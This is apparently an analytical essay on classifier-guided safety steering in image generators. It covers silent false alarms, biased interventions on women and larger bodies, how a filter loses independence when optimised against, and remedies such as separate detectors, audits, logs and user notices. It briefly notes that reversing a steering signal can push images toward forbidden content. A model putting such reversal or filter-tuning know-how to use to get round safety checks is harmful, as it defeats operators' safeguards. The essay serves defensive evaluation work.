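Even a classifier that played no part in the steering can overstate the improvement. In the CoPro test of Decoupled Safety Control, human raters saw only about a third of the improvement recorded by Q16, which was not used for steering. Classifiers can miss the same content because they learned from similar images or because nobody labelled that kind of content, and only people can reveal these shared errors.

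### False alarms without a refusal

When a filter wrongly blocks a picture, the user sees a refusal and can complain or try again. A steering classifier that makes the same mistake changes the picture without telling the user. A swimmer might appear in a T-shirt, for example, and the user might blame the wording of the prompt. Most people would probably prefer this to a refusal, but the operator doesn't get the complaints that would have exposed the mistake.

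DALL·E 3's classifier shows how common such mistakes can be. On one test set, OpenAI reported a false alarm rate of 10.4 percent for the final version. New training settings had lowered the rate from 22.3 to 16.9 percent, and correcting labels had lowered it further to 9.6 percent, but later changes to the training data raised it slightly. The share of racy images caught hardly changed, from 88.9 to 88.1 percent.

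The original labels reflected the prompts more than the pictures, so they may have taught the classifier to flag harmless images that resembled the results of suspicious prompts. Even at the final false-positive rate, about one in ten acceptable images on that test would have triggered a guided second run. The test may not represent ordinary requests, so DALL·E 3 did not necessarily alter a tenth of all harmless pictures. OpenAI's description of the second run doesn't mention telling users about it.

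Silent changes matter most when the user needs an accurate picture. A teacher who asks for an illustration of a breast examination might receive one in which the patient is fully dressed, which may look good but be useless for teaching. OpenAI reports that early versions of DALL·E 3 sometimes produced nudity in medical contexts, and it treated these images as policy violations. Covering the patient is correct under that policy but a false alarm under one that allows medical nudity.

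Average scores can hide this damage. The prior preservation score, for example, is 1 for an unchanged picture. If a safeguard leaves 95 of 100 harmless pictures untouched and lowers the scores of the other five to 0.6, the average is 0.98. A safeguard that changed all 100 pictures very slightly could get the same average. To measure the harm from false alarms, researchers would have to report results separately for the acceptable pictures that triggered steering.

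### Whose pictures change

False alarms may affect some groups more than others. OpenAI found that images of women were over-represented in the sexual imagery its filters removed from DALL·E 3's training data. It says this may be because public image collections contain more sexualised images of women, because the classifier learned a bias, or both. OpenAI made its broad filters less selective and added specific filters for content such as graphic sexualisation, which it says reduced the model's bias against generating women.

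The same two causes could make a steering classifier intervene more often in images of women. An early version of DALL·E 3 produced unwanted suggestive pictures, especially of women, so some of the extra interventions would be justified. A difference in flag rates can't separate the justified interventions from those caused by bias. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), for example, ran a sexual-content detector on generated images and compared flag rates by gender and race to measure how the generator portrays women. A difference between groups could also come from the detector.

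A fairer test would count flags only on images that people have judged acceptable. If a classifier flags 12 percent of acceptable pictures of women and 4 percent of acceptable pictures of men, steering could needlessly change three times as large a share of the pictures of women, regardless of how the generator portrays them. Automatic gender labels could distort this test. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* also found that gender classifiers make more errors for some combinations of gender and race.

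Body size can also affect a classifier's score. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) describes early detectors that judged nudity by the proportion of skin in a picture and could misclassify people in bikinis, especially those with larger bodies. A sampler guided by such a score could lower it by adding clothes, but also by making the person thinner or showing them from farther away.

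Art poses a related problem. Chen and colleagues list the interpretation of abstract or artistic content as one reason detectors and people disagree. An operator might allow a nude in the style of a Renaissance painting, but a classifier that treats all nudes alike would steer the diffusion model to add clothes.

The best evidence that a biased score can change who appears in a picture comes from image-quality scores. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) took starting noise that produced a person of a particular race and gender from a neutral prompt, such as "A photo of a doctor", and adjusted it to raise a quality score. With the score ImageReward, 76.1 percent of the non-White subjects became White. The figure was 89.2 percent with HPS, another score trained on human preferences, and 36.2 percent with CLIP. White subjects almost always remained White.

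In a separate test with prompts that specified gender and race but did not ask for sexual content, a score called PickScore raised the share of images that a detector flagged as sexual by an average of 19 points for women and 7 for men. The scores themselves already favored certain groups. Abdel Magid and colleagues compared closely matched pictures of people and found that HPS and ImageReward generally ranked White subjects highest, even for negative descriptions such as "dishonest".

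The race results are also partly circular, because the researchers assigned race by comparing each image's CLIP features with those of photographs of people who had reported their race, and HPS is a modified version of CLIP. Some of the measured change could therefore come from features that CLIP detects and people don't, though this can't explain all of it, since the example pictures show visible changes. The method also searches directly over the starting noise, which gives it more freedom than most safety steering has.

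Na and colleagues used embedding guidance, a method designed for safety, with CLIP to balance the numbers of men and women in pictures of workers. Without guidance, Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew no men among 250 nurses and four women among 250 farmers. At the strongest setting, it drew 117 male nurses and 98 female farmers, with some loss of image quality. The researchers intended this change, but it shows that the method can change a subject's gender while the written prompt stays the same. If a moderation classifier gave women higher nudity scores than men in similar clothes, guidance could lower the score by making the subject look male.

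None of these studies measured how often steering with a moderation classifier changes acceptable pictures of different groups. The risk to women, people with larger bodies and users who want medical or artistic images is plausible, but its size is unknown.

### Remedies for coupling

The most direct remedy is a final filter that uses a different detector. In the opening example, a detector that catches 80 percent of harmful images would leave 5 if it checked all 1,000 images. If it checked only the 90 steered images, it would catch 12 of the 15 harmful ones among them, leaving 13 harmful images in total. Checking only the steered images could still be worthwhile when the detector is a slow vision-language model.

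An operator also has to keep this filter separate during development. Repeatedly adjusting the guidance scale to lower the filter's flag rate is a way of optimising against it, though slower than using a gradient. Shared training labels make the filter less independent too. For example, a Microsoft service helped to correct the labels for DALL·E 3's classifier, so it would be a less independent check than its separate ownership suggests.

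Using the same classifier for steering and filtering also has an advantage, because it steers images towards the standard that the operator enforces. A filter with a different standard will reject some images after the system has already used computation to steer them. If an operator has one strong classifier and one weak one, the strong one is probably more useful as the filter, because it can catch some steering failures and no later step would catch the filter's own mistakes. However, the weak classifier will then repair fewer images during steering and alter more acceptable ones.

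Human audits can find errors that all the detectors share, and they work much better when the operator records which images it steered. In the opening example, which leaves out false alarms, 25 of the 1,000 delivered images are harmful, and a random sample of 100 would miss all of them about 7 percent of the time. Of the 90 steered images, 15 are harmful, and a random sample of only 20 would miss all of them less than 2 percent of the time. Auditors still need to check some unsteered images, because those include the 10 harmful images that the classifier originally missed.

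People disagree about what is harmful, and Quaye and colleagues argue that no single definition of safety can fit everyone. Auditors with different backgrounds would help, and so would a written policy that covers cases such as medical nudity. The audit should also include requests likely to cause false alarms, because a sample of ordinary requests will contain few such requests.

A useful log would record the classifier's score before and after steering, the category it detected and the guidance strength. For a sample of requests, the operator could also run the same prompt and starting noise without guidance. By comparing the two pictures, the operator can tell whether steering repaired a harmful image, failed to repair it or changed an acceptable one, which isn't clear from the steered picture alone. This requires an extra run, and some of the unguided pictures will be forbidden content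 that the operator has to protect or delete. The operator should also restrict access to the steering system, because reversing a steering signal can push images towards the content it was meant to prevent.

Telling the user that a safeguard changed the picture would restore some of the feedback that a refusal provides. The teacher in the medical example would know that the patient's clothes were not random, and could report the mistake. Someone testing the system would also learn that the classifier had reacted, as they would from a refusal. Some methods make tiny corrections to a large share of images, and a notice on every one would soon become meaningless, so the operator could show notices only for corrections above a set strength.
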